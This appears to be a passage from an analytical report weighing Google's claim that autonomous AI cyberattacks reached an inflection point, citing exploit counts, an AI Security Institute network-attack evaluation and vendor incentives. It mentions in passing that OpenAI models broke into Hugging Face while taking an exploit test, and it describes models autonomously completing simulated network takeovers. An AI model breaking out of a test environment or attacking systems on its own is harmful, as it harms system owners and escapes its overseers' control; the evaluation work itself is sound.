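Townsend cites Rapid7's finding that attackers take three days on average to exploit a high-severity flaw. At that pace, the hotel chain, which got its fix on Monday and installed it on Friday, would have been attacked on Thursday. Installing the fix on Tuesday would have stopped the attack, whether it came from Dana's framework or a skilled person.

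Hultquist remarked that attackers still mostly go after known, unfixed flaws, and Google likewise wrote that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same". If the methods are old and the novelty is speed and scale, Google needs figures for both from before and after the supposed inflection point to support its claim. Google could instead argue that the change in kind is in who does the work. The evidence from exploit_agent supports that argument much better than the counts do, at least up to the break-in.

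### Hundreds of exploits that mostly failed

PHP's developers fixed the two flaws known as PHP2Shell on 21 October. Hundreds of supposed exploits followed, but most didn't work. In the November report, Google complained of "LLM-generated exploits that are claimed to work but don't". InternetUA notes that defenders still had to check them, which took time away from other work.

A count of published exploits would have shown an enormous spike that week, but it would have been very weak evidence of how many attacks succeeded. Any count of AI-assisted attempts, such as requests that reach a website or scripts on a forum, has the same problem. Language models make attempts easier to make, so attempts can multiply while break-ins barely change.

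The failures are only partly reassuring. Many of the people who published these exploits may never have tested them. A framework that runs its own draft exploits can detect when one fails and try another, and it needs only one that works. If 2 exploits out of 300 work, defenders waste time checking the other 298, and an attacker can use the 2 working ones on every unpatched server.

### What models can do in a test

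A controlled test avoids most of these problems, because the testers know exactly what the model did and whether a person helped. But ExploitGym, the test OpenAI's models were taking when they broke into Hugging Face, measures only how well a model finds and exploits flaws, so a high score doesn't show that the model can carry out a whole attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, has a test closer to Google's scale. It built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the entire network. The model gets an objective and then works alone.

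GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, completed 9.8 with the same computing budget. In April the institute reported that, with ten times that budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. AI companies have released stronger models since then, so by November the best model would probably have scored higher.

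In those three attempts the institute's staff, like Dana, set the goal and AI did the rest. Had these been real attacks, they would have met any plausible version of Level 5, seven months before Google's announcement.

However, the simulated network was an easy target because no defenders were watching it and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. On a real network, alarms can end an attack, and security software blocked some of what ARTEX users tried. The testers had also made sure that a route to the final goal existed, which a real attacker can't count on. The result shows what a model can do against a weakly defended company, but not how it would do against a well-defended target such as a bank.

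The scores don't establish whether ability began to improve faster, either. A gain of 6 steps in about two months is a faster rate than a gain of 8.1 steps in about 18 months, but the two-month comparison used a larger budget. The steps also differ in difficulty, so a model that gets past one hard step may quickly complete several easy ones.

The test does suggest how steady progress could produce a sudden change. In a simplified case, an agent has the same chance of completing each of Mandiant's eight stages and gets no second try. At 50% per stage, it completes the whole attack 0.4% of the time (0.5⁸). At 70% it does so about 6% of the time, and at 90% about 43%. An attacker watching only for complete attacks would see almost none for a long time and then a rapid rise, even if the models had improved at an even pace. Google's threshold could be real in this sense without a jump in the underlying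 technology.

The capability shown in the April test would still take time to reach criminals. Most ARTEX attackers used cheap Chinese models rather than the strongest models, and Mythos Preview was at first available only to selected organisations. The test result is therefore better evidence of what attackers might do later than of what they were doing in April.

### A forecast of something that had arrived

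GTIG expected simple attacks with little or no human role to appear within three months (by mid-February 2027) and complex ones to spread within six (by mid-May), according to InternetUA, citing BleepingComputer.

The second prediction fits the November announcement well. As far as anyone has shown, exploit_agent had run unattended only up to the break-in, so attacks that also cover the later stages would be a further step.

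The first is harder to reconcile with Google's own statement that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". InternetUA says that in the simple attacks, several specialised agents look for targets, find weaknesses, make tools to exploit them and try to get in. That nearly describes exploit_agent, except that a person may have searched for its targets. GTIG may have meant that such attacks would become *common* within three months, or it may not have counted a pilot on one server as an arrival. The forecast may also have lost a qualification in translation or in the reporting by two news sites.

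If GTIG meant that such attacks would become common, the forecast is the part of Google's case most relevant to whether there was an inflection point in the strict sense. After an inflection point, the number of attacks should keep climbing faster in the following months, and in November 2026 those months were still to come. The forecast could turn out to be wrong, which is a point in its favour, but to check it, Google would have to publish how many such attacks it had seen by November and then count new ones in the same way.

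### Google's interest in the answer

Google announced the inflection point together with a product to address it. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), published the same day as the report, says attackers are shifting to autonomous attacks and presents Google AI Threat Defense as a way to counter them. According to Mancini, the product combines Gemini and other models with Mandiant's expertise and tools that rank and repair flaws automatically. Hultquist said in the same announcement that defenders would have to "embrace agentic defense" or risk falling behind. This advice may well be right, but Google has a commercial interest in it because it sells such defenses.

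Customers can put off responding to a steady rise until next year's budget, so a turning point makes a better sales pitch. That gives Google a reason to prefer phrases like "critical inflection point" and "era", and perhaps to repeat August's figure of 22 instead of the average of 11.

Google also published a good deal that weakens its sales pitch. In September it said it had seen no fully autonomous pipelines, and it told readers not to blame the rise in exploitation on a flood of zero-days. In November it acknowledged that the frameworks are noisy and that many AI-written exploits fail, Matthews reports. A company that wanted only to frighten customers would have left out these statements. Google also sells Gemini, so it has some reason not to make language models look like weapons.

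Like Google, Rapid7 and Cisco profit when customers worry about attacks, yet Rapid7 found AI in only 8% of incidents, and in the summer Cisco's researchers were still waiting for a sharp rise. Their figures are a useful check on Google's counts but not on the level, because Google wrote the definition, chose the cases and assigned the grade.
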